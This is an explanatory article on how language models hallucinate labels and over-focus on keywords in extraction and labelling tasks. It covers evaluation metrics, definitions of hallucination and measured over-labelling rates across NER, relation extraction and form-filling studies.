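# Hallucination and keyword overfocus in language models that extract and label text

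## What are extraction and labelling tasks, and how does a language model do them?

Information extraction is the part of natural language processing that turns text into structured data, such as database rows. For example, a program might read business news and list which company owns which, or sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable. In structured tasks like these, the answer must be a label, a marked piece of the text or a filled-in field, not free prose. Specialised programs did most of this work until recently, but large language models, which produce text in reply to written instructions, now do a growing share of it.

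Two kinds of error come up repeatedly in research on such models. In hallucination, the model returns an item or label that the text does not support, or a label that is not on the permitted list. In keyword overfocus, the model bases its answer on one or a few prominent words even though the rest of the text supports a different answer.

### Five common tasks

Named entity recognition (NER) means finding the names in a text and giving each a type, such as person, organisation or location. Each marked name is a span, a continuous stretch of the input. A name's type depends on its context. In "Blair arrived in Washington", a system should mark "Washington" as a location. The textbook chapter *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) also gives a sentence in which Washington is a sports team leading a series by two games to one.

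Relation extraction identifies the connection that a text states between two entities. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Information Extraction*, take a news report that quotes "spokesman Tim Wagner" of American Airlines and extract the fact that Wagner is a spokesman for that airline.

Event extraction identifies something that happened and who or what took part. *Pushing the Limits of ChatGPT on NLP Tasks* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a protester who stabbed an officer with a paper cutter. The event type is "attack", "stabbed" is the trigger that reveals it, and "an officer" fills the role of target.

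Entity linking connects a mention to an entry in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia. *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking*, another textbook chapter, uses the question "What Chinese Dynasty came before the Yuan?" as an example. Here "Yuan" should be linked to the Yuan dynasty, although the word most often refers to the currency. Other cases need knowledge from outside the text. *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking* (2025) gives the example of "the Big Apple", which means New York City.

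Text classification assigns a category to a whole text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. The permitted categories are called the label set. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, give sorting mail and grading homework as everyday examples of classification.

### When the right answer is "none"

A sentence may contain no names, or it may mention two people without stating a connection between them. Such an input is a null instance, and the right answer is "none". In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a person named Baldwin remarks that JetBlue's chief executive, Dave Barger, was unavailable. The correct label for the pair "Baldwin" and "chief executive" is "no relation" because the title belongs to Barger, even though the sentence contains a person, a title and a company close together.

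Most candidates in real text are null. In NER, most words are not part of a name. In relation extraction, every pair of mentions is a candidate, so *n* mentions give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 candidates. The airline report that Jurafsky and Martin use as a running example has 13 mentions and therefore 78 pairs, but they identify only seven relations in it.

Larger collections have the same imbalance. TACRED, a widely used relation-extraction dataset from Stanford, contains 106,264 examples and 41 relation types, and 79.5% of the examples are labelled "no relation". These negative examples were kept so that systems trained on the data would not learn to predict relations where there are none. *M-BRe* (2025) used language models to search 4,401 unlabelled sentences for relations and also found that relations were very sparse.

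Entity linking has its own null answer, NIL, for a person or place with no entry in the knowledge base. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026), a study of historical documents, found that models tended to pick an existing entry when a single prompt covered the whole job. Asking separately whether any entry fitted helped them recognise more NIL cases. But on a dataset where NIL was rare, the separate question made the models answer NIL too often. How much a cautious model gains therefore depends on how many null instances the material contains.

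### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score a model by comparing its answers with gold annotation, the answers that human annotators gave for the same texts. Accuracy alone is a poor measure when most instances are null. A program that answered "no relation" to everything in TACRED would be right 79.5% of the time without ever finding a relation.

The usual measures instead count three things. True positives (TP) are items that the model returned and the gold annotation contains. False positives (FP) are items that the model returned and the gold annotation lacks. False negatives (FN) are gold items that the model missed. Hockenmaier, in *CS447 Natural Language Processing*, a set of course slides, gives the formulas:

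- precision: P = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall: R = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two: F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a few news paragraphs contain 10 names. A model marks 12 spans, and 8 of them are correct. Precision is 8/12, or 67%; recall is 8/10, or 80%; and F1 is 73%. If the model also marks 6 spans in paragraphs that contain no names, recall stays at 80% because there were no new names to miss. Precision drops to 8/18, or 44%, and F1 drops to 57%.

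Over-labelling, the form of hallucination in which a model gives a null instance a label, therefore lowers precision but does not affect recall. A test set cannot reveal over-labelling if every sentence in it contains something to label.

F1 alone doesn't show whether a system tends to extract wrong answers or miss right ones. On TACRED, Stanford reports 86.9% precision and 23.2% recall for a system of patterns, which means it was seldom wrong in what it extracted but missed most of what was there. Its F1 was 36.6%. A neural network from the same period had 65.7% precision and 64.5% recall, for an F1 of 65.1%.

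The gold annotations also contain mistakes, and some apparent false positives are correct answers that the annotators missed. Stanford now recommends considering a corrected version of TACRED, which fixes a substantial share of the labels in the development and test sets.

### Picking a label and writing an answer

An encoder model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, does NER by choosing one tag for each word. In the standard scheme, B marks the first word of a name, I marks a later word inside it, and O marks a word outside any name. Each entity type has its own B and I tags, so *n* types need 2*n* + 1 tags, or nine for four types. The words "Jane Villanueva of United" receive B-PER, I-PER, O and B-ORG.

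Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-NER*, set out the mechanism in two steps. The encoder first turns each word into a vector *h*, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. A small network then converts *h* into a score for each tag, and the softmax function rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p = softmax(MLP(*h*))

The encoder can choose the wrong tag or over-label, but it cannot return a tenth tag or a name that isn't in the sentence, because neither is among its options.

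Unless extra software restricts its output, a language model can write a label outside the allowed set. It writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing from a vocabulary that covers ordinary language, and the label set is only an instruction in the prompt. For example, one prompt in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a study of relation extraction, includes the instruction "You MUST choose exactly one label from this allowed set". Under the same prompt, the model has to give the relation "that holds" between two entities, which implies that one does. If the allowed set lacks a "no relation" label, a null instance has no correct answer.

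The designer must also decide what form the written answer should take. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, compared five output formats. Three of them, applied to a short sentence from Sun and colleagues, look like this:

| Format | Answer for "In 2002, Musk founded SpaceX" |
|---|---|
| Inline marks | `In 2002, <person>Musk</person> founded <organization>SpaceX</organization>` |
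| JSON, grouped by type | `{"PERSON": ["Musk"], "ORGANIZATION": ["SpaceX"]}` |
| JSON with character offsets | `[{"text": "Musk", "label": "PERSON", "start": 9, "end": 13}, {"text": "SpaceX", "label": "ORGANIZATION", "start": 22, "end": 28}]` |

With inline marks, the model copies the sentence and inserts tags. JSON, a common notation for structured data, is easier for other software to read, but the grouped version does not show which occurrence of a repeated name the model labelled. Offsets show this by giving each span's position in characters from the start of the sentence, but they require the model to count characters.

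The choice of output format greatly affects scores. Zhan and colleagues trained eight open models, from the LLaMA, Qwen, Granite and Gemma families, on each format. On two datasets without overlapping names, the average F1 was 91.7% for inline tags of the kind shown above, 90.8% for grouped JSON and 53.9% for offsets. The models and texts were the same for each format, so much of the loss with offsets reflects how the models had to report the names, and a low score alone does not show that a model misread the text.

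Wang and colleagues had a similar problem in 2023 with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The obvious format was one tag per word, so that "Columbus is a city" became "LOC O O O". GPT-3 had difficulty producing the same number of tags as words, especially in long sentences, so the researchers had it copy the sentence and put special symbols around the names instead.

### Demonstrations and fine-tuning

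One of the two main ways to show a language model how a task works is a demonstration, which is a worked example in the prompt, such as a sentence followed by the same sentence with its names correctly marked. According to Wang and colleagues, demonstrations set the format of the output, since the model tends to imitate the examples, and provide evidence about the task, such as what counts as a location. Demonstrations do not change the model's parameters, so the next prompt has to include them again.

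Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it further on labelled examples of the task, often thousands of them. Afterwards, the prompt needs no examples. Developers normally fine-tune encoder models, so many published studies compare an encoder fine-tuned on a full training set with a language model given a handful of demonstrations.

The model's performance depends heavily on the demonstrations in the prompt. Sun and colleagues found that ChatGPT's F1 on CoNLL 2003, a standard NER dataset, rose from 68.4% with randomly chosen demonstrations to 84.8% with demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the test sentence. They measured similarity with an encoder model fine-tuned on the full training set, so the improved system relied on more than a language model and a few examples.

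### The 2023 diagnosis

The habit of naming hallucination and keyword overfocus together began with that same study, which Sun and colleagues released in June 2023. They wanted to know why ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, did worse than fine-tuned encoder models on most language tasks. They tested it on 21 datasets covering 10 tasks: question answering, commonsense reasoning, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), sentiment analysis, NER, relation extraction, event extraction and three kinds of grammatical analysis.

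Their abstract gives three causes. First, ChatGPT accepted at most 4,096 tokens of input, so a prompt could hold only a small fraction of the training examples. Second, ChatGPT generates text, which is a poor match for tasks that call for labels. Third, language models have "intrinsic pitfalls", such as hallucination and excessive focus on certain keywords. The introduction adds that the prompts had not made full use of ChatGPT's ability to reason.

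Sun and colleagues used "hallucination" to mean confident false positives, especially labels on inputs that contain nothing to label. Wang and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, give an example in which GPT-3 was asked to mark locations in "Rare Hendrix song sells for $17" and marked "Hendrix". Sun and colleagues illustrate keyword overfocus with a text that begins "The news agency reports that the government". When asked for its topic, ChatGPT answered "news". To reduce false positives, they proposed self-verification, which uses a second prompt to ask the model whether its first answer is correct. They proposed paraphrasing the input to reduce keyword overfocus.

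When Sun and colleagues combined all their techniques, ChatGPT matched or beat the encoder model RoBERTa on 17 of the 21 datasets. The combination worked well, but this is weak evidence that the "pitfalls" are a cause of poor performance, because the study reports task scores and not how often either failure occurred. On CoNLL 2003, the techniques aimed at the token limit (better-chosen demonstrations, and voting across the answers to several prompts) account for 19.8 of the 20.5 points gained over random demonstrations. It is also doubtful that keyword overfocus is "intrinsic", since Sun and colleagues attribute it partly to the small number of demonstrations in the prompt. If they are right, it is partly a consequence of the token limit.

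The other two causes are less convincing now. Wang and colleagues noted as early as 2023 that GPT-4 accepted more than 20,000 tokens. Sun and colleagues blamed the mismatch for their remaining shortfall in NER, where ChatGPT reached 88.9% on CoNLL 2003 against RoBERTa's 93.0%. But Zhan and colleagues later fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open model, to write its answers with inline brackets, and it scored 93.85%, slightly above the best encoder-based system in their comparison. A model can evidently do the task well by writing the answer out, at least after training and on general text. On GENIA, a biomedical dataset, Zhan and colleagues' best language model was still about four points behind.

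The "pitfalls" are harder to judge from the 2023 work because Sun and colleagues call their model "ChatGPT" without giving a version, and OpenAI has since replaced it. Their diagnosis needs testing on newer models. There is some sign that over-labelling persists in later models. *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (2025) reports that a language model still frequently asserted relations between unrelated entities.

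## What counts as a hallucination when the answer is a label or a piece of the text?

Most research on hallucination concerns free prose, such as summaries and chatbot replies. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of that research, defines hallucination as fluent text that is factually wrong or unsupported by outside evidence.

They use the common division into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In their example, a model names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that can't be checked against the source, though it may be true. In their example, the model correctly names Jane Austen but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which the reference text doesn't mention.

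An extraction should record what a particular document states, so a fact the document doesn't state is a wrong extraction even if it is true. For example, a model would be wrong to extract "American Airlines, based in, Texas" from a news report that mentions the airline and its spokesman but not where the airline has its headquarters.

Sun and colleagues use "intrinsic" in a different sense in their 2023 diagnosis. They call hallucination an "intrinsic pitfall", meaning that it comes from the model itself and not from the prompt or the task format. The Texas example is an extrinsic hallucination, but it would also be an intrinsic pitfall if a general tendency to add remembered facts caused it.

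A model can hallucinate even when it chooses from a fixed list of labels. If it answers "works for" about two people whom the text does not connect, the claim is unsupported even though the label is permitted. Alansari and Luqman write that hallucination is less frequent in tasks such as sentiment analysis, where the model chooses from a few fixed options and has less room to fabricate. That is reasonable for invented content.

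### Forms of hallucination in structured tasks

One form is over-labelling. In *Empirical Study of Zero-Shot NER with ChatGPT*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) describe GPT-3.5 labelling "silver medal" as a location in a sentence about an athlete who won one. Models can also over-label relations. *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* gives an example about applying a model to one language task "instead of" another. The language model returned the relation "compare" for the two tasks, but the right answer was "no relation".

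Unlike an encoder model, a language model can also return a span that is not in the text, such as "Milan" from a sentence that mentions only "Inter".

Labels outside the label set are a separate problem. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023), in *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*, tested two models on a dataset with five permitted relations, including "work for", "live in" and "kill". Flan-T5 Large, a small open model from Google, produced more than 120 different relation types, most of them unrelated to the five. GPT-3's invented labels were often closer to the correct label. For a sentence about Charles Guiteau shooting President Garfield, it wrote "shot by" where the gold annotation had "kill". In sentiment work, the evaluation *ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the chatbot returned the unlisted emotion "satisfaction" and misspelt a listed one as "curiousity".

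Some of these cases do more harm than others. A program can map "curiousity" to "curiosity" automatically, and a person can see that "shot by" is a reasonable reading of the sentence. Most of Flan-T5's 120 types could not be repaired this way. Some of its outputs were also malformed, such as those that repeated a word or listed one entity where the format required two. These are formatting errors, not hallucinations, although a strict scoring program rejects both.

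When the label is an identifier from a large catalogue, a model may invent one. Most examples come from medical coding, which assigns standard codes to diagnoses and procedures. *AI-Driven Dental Procedure Coding* separates real codes that the clinical note does not support from codes that look valid but are missing from the official list. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) also counts deprecated codes, which are real but no longer active, separately from invalid ones. Each genuine code in that study's catalogue ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits. In most settings, more than 99% of the hallucinated codes had the wrong check digit, so software can catch nearly all of them without looking them up.

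Some non-existent codes are miswritten versions of the right code rather than inventions in the usual sense. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* has a separate category for typos and transposed digits. Such an error can also produce a real code for a different illness.

An invented field value is a plausible entry for a field that the source leaves empty. If a form has a "due date" field but the invoice gives no due date, a model might write "30 June". The nearest measured case uses pictures instead of text. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, listed 117 clinical features from 27 patient images and gave each an identifier. The researchers found that 57.3% of the identifiers were wrong, and they could not find 34.2% of the terms in the ontology.

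### When the model corrects its source

A model can also replace an error in the source with the truth. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student's text that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A model asked to summarise the text writes that Confucius was a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. This would mislead a teacher who wants to know what the student wrote. Li and colleagues call this harmful factuality and class it as an intrinsic hallucination, because the output contradicts the source even though it is true.

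To measure harmful factuality, researchers took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names with related but wrong ones, such as "Bohr" in place of "Einstein". They then asked models to summarise the texts, rephrase them or answer questions about them. An output counted as harmful factuality if it contained the original name and not the planted one.

In summaries, GPT-4o restored the original name in 5.35% of cases, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so about half as often. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models make more corrections because they know more. GPT-4o restored 11.81% of the names planted in the first quarter of a text but only 0.97% of those in the last quarter, perhaps partly because Wikipedia articles put their most important facts first. Telling the models to use only the given text roughly halved the restoration rate for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

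The three tasks did not include extraction, so these percentages do not show how often the problem occurs there. A model can reword the text when it summarizes, but in NER it is supposed to copy. The risk is clearest where the exact wording matters, as when someone extracts names from a historical record to study the record's mistakes.

### Telling hallucinations from errors of type and boundary

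Many NER errors involve a real name that the model has marked incorrectly. Xie and colleagues sorted NER errors into eight types, and Zhan and colleagues later illustrated the scheme with a sentence from CoNLL 2003: "Inter will be without suspended French defender Joceyln Angloma". The gold annotation marks "Inter" as an organisation, "French" as miscellaneous and "Joceyln Angloma" as a person.

| Error type | Example of the error | Hallucination? |
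|---|---|---|
| Type outside the label set | "Joceyln Angloma" as "player" | Yes |
| Wrong type from the label set | "Inter" as a location | No |
| Span contains the gold span | "defender Joceyln Angloma" as a person | No |
| Span lies inside the gold span | "Angloma" as a person | No |
| Span partly overlaps the gold span | "defender Joceyln" as a person | No |
| No overlap with any gold span | "suspended" as miscellaneous | Yes |
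| Span not in the text | "Milan" as an organisation | Yes |
| Omitted name | "French" left unmarked | No |

In the last column, both unsupported items and unlisted labels count as hallucinations, but researchers differ on what the term covers. Zhan and colleagues use "hallucinated" only for spans that are not in the text, whereas Sun and colleagues mainly mean over-labelling.

The number of errors that count as hallucinations depends heavily on the definition. Xie and colleagues counted 585 errors by GPT-3.5 on a Chinese news dataset in mid-2023. Only 3 of them (0.5%) were spans missing from the text, which is what Zhan and colleagues mean by hallucination. Another 334 had no overlap with any gold span, and 4 had a type outside the label set. Under a broader definition that includes all three kinds, hallucinations made up 58% of the errors.

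One form of hallucination can also increase while another decreases. When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about one entity type at a time, errors with no overlap fell from 334 to 220, but spans missing from the text rose from 3 to 36. A single "hallucination" figure would have hidden that rise. In 2026, Zhan and colleagues found no invented spans or types among the errors of a fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B, although the model still marked text that the gold annotation leaves unmarked.

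Some cases fit the scheme poorly. Sun and colleagues illustrate hallucination with the phrase "Hunan Office in Beijing", in which ChatGPT marks "Hunan" as a location. But the phrase contains a real location, Beijing, so it is not a null instance. If the gold annotation treats "Hunan Office" as an organisation, then "Hunan" lies inside a gold span, and ChatGPT got the boundary and type wrong.

The sentence about Inter misspells the footballer's first name, which is Jocelyn. A model that wrote "Jocelyn Angloma" would have found the right person and corrected the typo, but it would have returned a span that is not in the text.

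### Two ways to measure hallucination

For null instances, the hallucination rate (HR) is the share to which the model gives a label. *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* defines it for relation extraction:

HR = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall on the "no relation" class

The formula counts false negatives because it treats "no relation" as the class that the model has to find. TP is the number of null pairs that the model correctly answers with "no relation", and FN is the number to which it assigns some relation. Each of these mistakes is also a false positive for the relation that the model chose. If a test has 200 null pairs and the model assigns a relation to 30 of them, HR is 30/200, or 15%. The same paper reports a far higher rate, 96.9%, for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Alibaba.

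Unlike precision, HR does not depend on how many null instances the test contains. This makes it easier to compare across datasets, but a model with a low HR can still produce many false relations. The airline report in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook has 78 pairs of mentions and seven relations, which leaves 71 null pairs. At an HR of 10%, a model would add about seven false relations, so its precision would be about 50% even if it found every real one.

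HR also doesn't measure how a model handles pairs that do have a relation. A model that always answers "no relation" would score a perfect 0%, so HR needs to be reported with recall on the related pairs. In NER, researchers must first decide what counts as a null instance, because almost every word is outside a name. One practical choice is to use sentences without names and count how many of them the model marks as containing one.

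Invented identifiers need a different measure, and there are two versions:

- share of all outputs = outputs with an invented identifier / all outputs
- share of distinct outputs = different invented identifiers / all different identifiers produced

Suppose a model writes 100 codes for a set of hospital records. The abbreviation "WBC" (white blood cell count) occurs 30 times, and each time the model gives it the same non-existent code. The other 70 outputs are 35 real codes, each used twice. Invented codes make up 30% of all outputs but only 1 in 36, or 3%, of the distinct codes. If the model had invented a different code for "WBC" each time, invented codes would still make up 30% of all outputs, but 30 in 65, or 46%, of the distinct codes.

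A hospital can use the share of all outputs that are hallucinated to estimate how many entries it would have to correct, while the share of distinct outputs measures how varied the hallucinations are. Repeated abbreviations may matter a great deal in practice, since *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* found that "WBC" and other abbreviations from routine blood tests were among the phrases most likely to receive a hallucinated code. That study reports shares of outputs, and found that 18% to 54% of codes were invalid when models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked without retrieval.

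Counting documents instead of codes can change which type of error appears more common. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* distinguishes "misuse" of a real code from "nonsense", a code that does not exist. Misuse occurred in more of the surgical reports (13%, compared with 6.2% for nonsense). But there were more nonsense codes overall (18.8 per 100 reports, compared with 15.6 misused codes), because they were concentrated in fewer reports.

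### Why a false positive is not always a hallucination

Type and boundary errors also count as false positives, though some are matters of convention. In an example from *ChatIE* (2023), ChatGPT labelled "China" as a geopolitical entity where the gold annotation was "location", and the researchers considered ChatGPT's answer reasonable.

The gold annotation may also have gaps. Zhan and colleagues describe a sentence about a contract to play "in the Super 12 next year", in which LLaMA 3.1 8B marked "Super 12" as miscellaneous. The gold annotation leaves it unmarked, so this counts as an error with no overlap. But it is hard to call this a hallucination, because Super 12 was a rugby competition and their instructions to the model list events under "miscellaneous".

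Wadhwa and colleagues tried to measure how common such cases were by asking human judges whether each of GPT-3's apparent false positives was really wrong. The judges accepted 51.67% of them as correct on a dataset of drug side effects and 50.27% on the dataset with five relations. In one case, a patient developed severe breathing difficulty after an injection of goserelin acetate. The gold annotation lists only "flare" as the side effect, so GPT-3's answer, "severe dyspnea", counted as a false positive.

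Those figures are from an old model, and the judges may have been generous. The researchers also count as correct a fine-tuned Flan-T5's answer that Crawford is in Texas. This is true, but the sentence says only that Crawford is near Waco and that Waco has the oldest university in Texas. A strict judge could call the answer an extrinsic hallucination.

In *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (January 2026), Liu, Nishida and colleagues used LLaMA 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini to label biomedical passages with concepts from a catalogue of biological processes. They then read 20 randomly chosen passages, which had 37 gold concepts and 104 apparent false positives, and classified the remaining errors.

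| Category | What happened | Number | Share of 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-generalisation | The model took a partial observation as evidence of a whole process | 31 | 29.8% |
| Inferential overreach | The model added causal steps that the passage does not state | 28 | 26.9% |
| Missing gold | The passage supports the answer, but the annotators left it out | 18 | 17.3% |
| Lexical triggering | A prominent word prompted an associated concept | 11 | 10.6% |
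| Wrong level of detail | The concept was too broad or too narrow | 11 | 10.6% |
| Shift of topic | The concept came from another branch, such as memory instead of learning | 5 | 4.8% |

About one in six apparent false positives was therefore a correct answer. The 16 errors of detail or topic resemble type errors in NER, since the model found something real but misclassified it. In the remaining 70 cases (67%), the model output a process that the passage did not support.

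Lexical triggering is the closest category to keyword overfocus. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the word "testis" led to the concept "male gonad development". Lexical triggering accounts for 10.6% of cases, far fewer than over-generalisation or overreach, which suggests that most hallucinations in this material had other causes.

The sample is too small to estimate the shares precisely. The 95% interval for lexical triggering would run from about 6% to 18% even if the 104 cases were independent, and cases from the same passage probably are not. The task may also have encouraged overreach, because the prompts explicitly asked for concepts that a passage implies without naming. The mix of errors could be different in tasks that extract only what a text states.

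The causes of the errors are less certain than the counts, because Liu and colleagues categorized each error by reading the passage and the answer. A reader can see that "testis" occurs in a passage, but can't tell from that whether the model would have answered differently without the word.

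## How often do models label things that are not there?

Measured rates of over-labelling range from 0% to 100%, depending on the task, the prompt and the model. Most of the recent measurements come from tests in which researchers give a model either pairs of unrelated terms or a form to fill in from a source that lacks some of the answers.

### Relations between unrelated terms

SciERC is a dataset of abstracts from AI papers, annotated with seven relations, such as a method being "used for" a task. *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 2024 Alibaba model, on it. Each prompt contained a sentence, two terms from it and the list of possible relations. The prompt included no solved examples, but it told the model to answer "no relation" if none existed.

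The model answered "no relation" for only 45 of the 1,475 null pairs. It assigned a relation to the other 1,430, a hallucination rate of 96.9%. It never answered "no relation" for a pair that had a relation.

The test also included 980 related pairs. The researchers first ran the model on these alone, with "no relation" removed from the list, and then on related and null pairs together. Both rows below show how well the model found the relations in the same 980 pairs.

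| Test | Correct relations | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related pairs only | 361 | 576 | 38.5% | 36.8% |
| Related and null pairs | 377 | 1,955 | 16.2% | 38.5% |

As in the earlier example with names, the null instances barely affected recall but cut precision by more than half. A benchmark without them would produce only the first row, which shows that the model confuses one relation with another but not that it is unable to output "none".

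The extra false positives were concentrated in a few relations. False positives for "Evaluate for", which links a metric to the thing it measures, rose from 248 to 851, which accounts for about 44% of the total increase. Those for "Conjunction" rose from 0 to 14. The model seems to have used a few labels as defaults for pairs it could not classify.

The drop in precision also depends on the share of null pairs in the test. The counts above imply that 60% of the pairs were null, but the same paper's table of datasets lists 90.2% for SciERC. If the model's rate for each kind of error stayed the same with 90.2% null pairs, its precision would be about 4%.

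### High recall in the hydropower study

Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction*, tested how models handle missing information in longer documents. They cut eight US hydropower licences into 209 passages of 1,000 words and asked seven open models to extract 17 facts from each, such as the county, the minimum water flow and the generating capacity. The models were supposed to return null for any fact the passage did not contain.

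For the small models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, the researchers report recall of 0.929 to 1.000 and precision of 0.151 to 0.432. These two ranges don't quite belong together. The 0.432 comes from a run of Llama 3B in which recall was only 0.616. The results for the simplest prompt, which asked for all 17 facts at once, are easier to compare:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 21.1% | 97.5% |
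| Llama 1B | 18.9% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3B | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 62.9% | 49.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.7% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 69.1% | 86.2% |
| Llama 70B | 58.6% | 87.5% |

The real evidence against the small models is their low precision, since about four in five of the values they returned were wrong. Yoon and colleagues argue that near-perfect recall is itself a sign of hallucination. A model that fills in every field will never leave out one that has a value, but a careful system that finds everything also has perfect recall. The study's own baseline, a conventional program built on hand-written rules, had 100% recall and 100% precision for the volume of water in storage.

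The recall figures are also doubtful. A model with 0.6 billion parameters seems unlikely to have read 97.5% of the values correctly. The scoring may have counted a wrong value as a false positive without also counting the right value as missed. In that case, recall would measure little more than how often a model wrote something in the field.

Precision counts both values invented for absent facts and values the model misread as errors, so it is not a hallucination rate either. Some values marked wrong may even be right, since GPT-4o mini produced the answer key, not a human expert. Yoon and colleagues also report that every model had an F1 of zero on two fields, annual mean flow and annual peak flow, which they attribute to the information being consistently absent from the documents. But if a field never has a true value, there can be no true positives, so F1 is zero whether a model invents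 one value or many.

### Results from older models

Researchers noticed over-labelling soon after they began using language models for extraction. Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *GPT-RE* that GPT-3 strongly tended to assign a relation to entity pairs that had none of the listed relations, even though the prompt allowed the answer "NULL". They compared GPT-3 with PURE, a fine-tuned encoder model, on four datasets. The GPT-3 scores below are for prompts with randomly chosen demonstrations.

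| Dataset | Share of null pairs | GPT-3 F1 | PURE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | 17.4% | 70.0% | 89.9% |
| TACRED | 79.4% | 32.5% | 69.7% |
| SciERC | 90.2% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| ACE05 | 95.6% | 9.0% | 70.1% |

GPT-3's score falls as null pairs become more common, while PURE's stays near 70% on the last three datasets. The datasets differ in other ways, so this pattern doesn't prove that null pairs were responsible. Wan and colleagues therefore ran SemEval and SciERC with and without their null pairs. Adding the null pairs lowered scores more on SciERC, where such pairs are far more common.

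Their explanation is that "NULL" has a confusing meaning. In many null pairs, the text states a relation between the two entities that is not on the list. GPT-3 detects the relation and assigns it a label from the list. The answer is still wrong, but this is a different mistake from linking two unrelated entities.

The same difficulty affects *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (Aguda, Siddagangappa and colleagues, 2024), a JPMorgan study of company filings. The researchers gave three models a sentence, two entities and a short list of relations that always included "no/other relation". In one example, the sentence says that the Mississippi Power Company was incorporated in November 1924 and admitted to do business in Mississippi on December 23. For the company and the December date, the experts chose "no/other relation", but the crowdworkers chose "formed on".

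Google's PaLM 2, given five demonstrations that included reasoning, was recorded as hallucinating on 80.7% of the pairs that experts had labelled "no/other relation", the highest rate in the study. The paper is less clear about what counted as a hallucination. Aguda and colleagues define the term as a relation outside the label set or an off-topic reply, but the most common examples they list are "agreement with", "shares of", "member of" and "subsidiary of", which appear elsewhere in the paper as ordinary answers. In most of these cases, therefore, the model probably applied a permitted relation where it should not have.

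GPT-4's rate was between 66.2% and 72.5%, depending on the prompt. MPT Instruct, a much smaller model, had the lowest rate, 46.4% with the simplest prompt. But its F1 with that prompt was only about 20%, compared with 67% for GPT-4, so its lower rate doesn't show that it labels text more accurately.

*NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) reports a test of named entity recognition in which GPT-3.5 labelled 5,885 news sentences from CoNLL 2003, with one demonstration in the prompt. The paper reports 45.6% "noise", which is 100% minus the F1 score and so includes every kind of error. Spans that were not names at all made up 45.4% of the errors. These shares imply that GPT-3.5 marked about 3,300 such spans, or 29% of everything it labelled.

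Crowdworkers who labelled the same sentences made a different mix of errors. Their labels had 36.6% noise, but only 10.2% of their errors were spans that were not names, and 61.9% were names they had missed. GPT-3.5's errors also carried over to an encoder model trained on its labels. The model reached an F1 of 62.6%, compared with 94.0% when it was trained on clean labels.

### Empty fields in forms

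Newer studies often use forms, where a null instance is an empty field. In *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026) tested models on handwritten maternity records from South Africa. They tried 17 models on four made-up forms, then nine of those models on 49 real ones. They define the hallucination rate as the share of empty fields that a model filled in.

| Model | Hallucination rate on real forms | Accuracy on filled fields |
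|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 64% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 51% |

These rates are far lower than Qwen's on SciERC. Some of the counted entries may be misreadings rather than inventions, since staff often wrote notes outside the intended boxes.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it reads almost nothing. On the made-up forms, the small open model Qwen2-VL-2B had a hallucination rate of 13%, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet read 67% of the filled fields correctly and Qwen read none. Qwen's overall accuracy was still 43% because leaving an empty field blank counted as correct. This also inflated the scores of better models. On the real forms, GPT-5.4 had 89% accuracy on dates and numbers when empty fields counted, but only 39% when they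 didn't.

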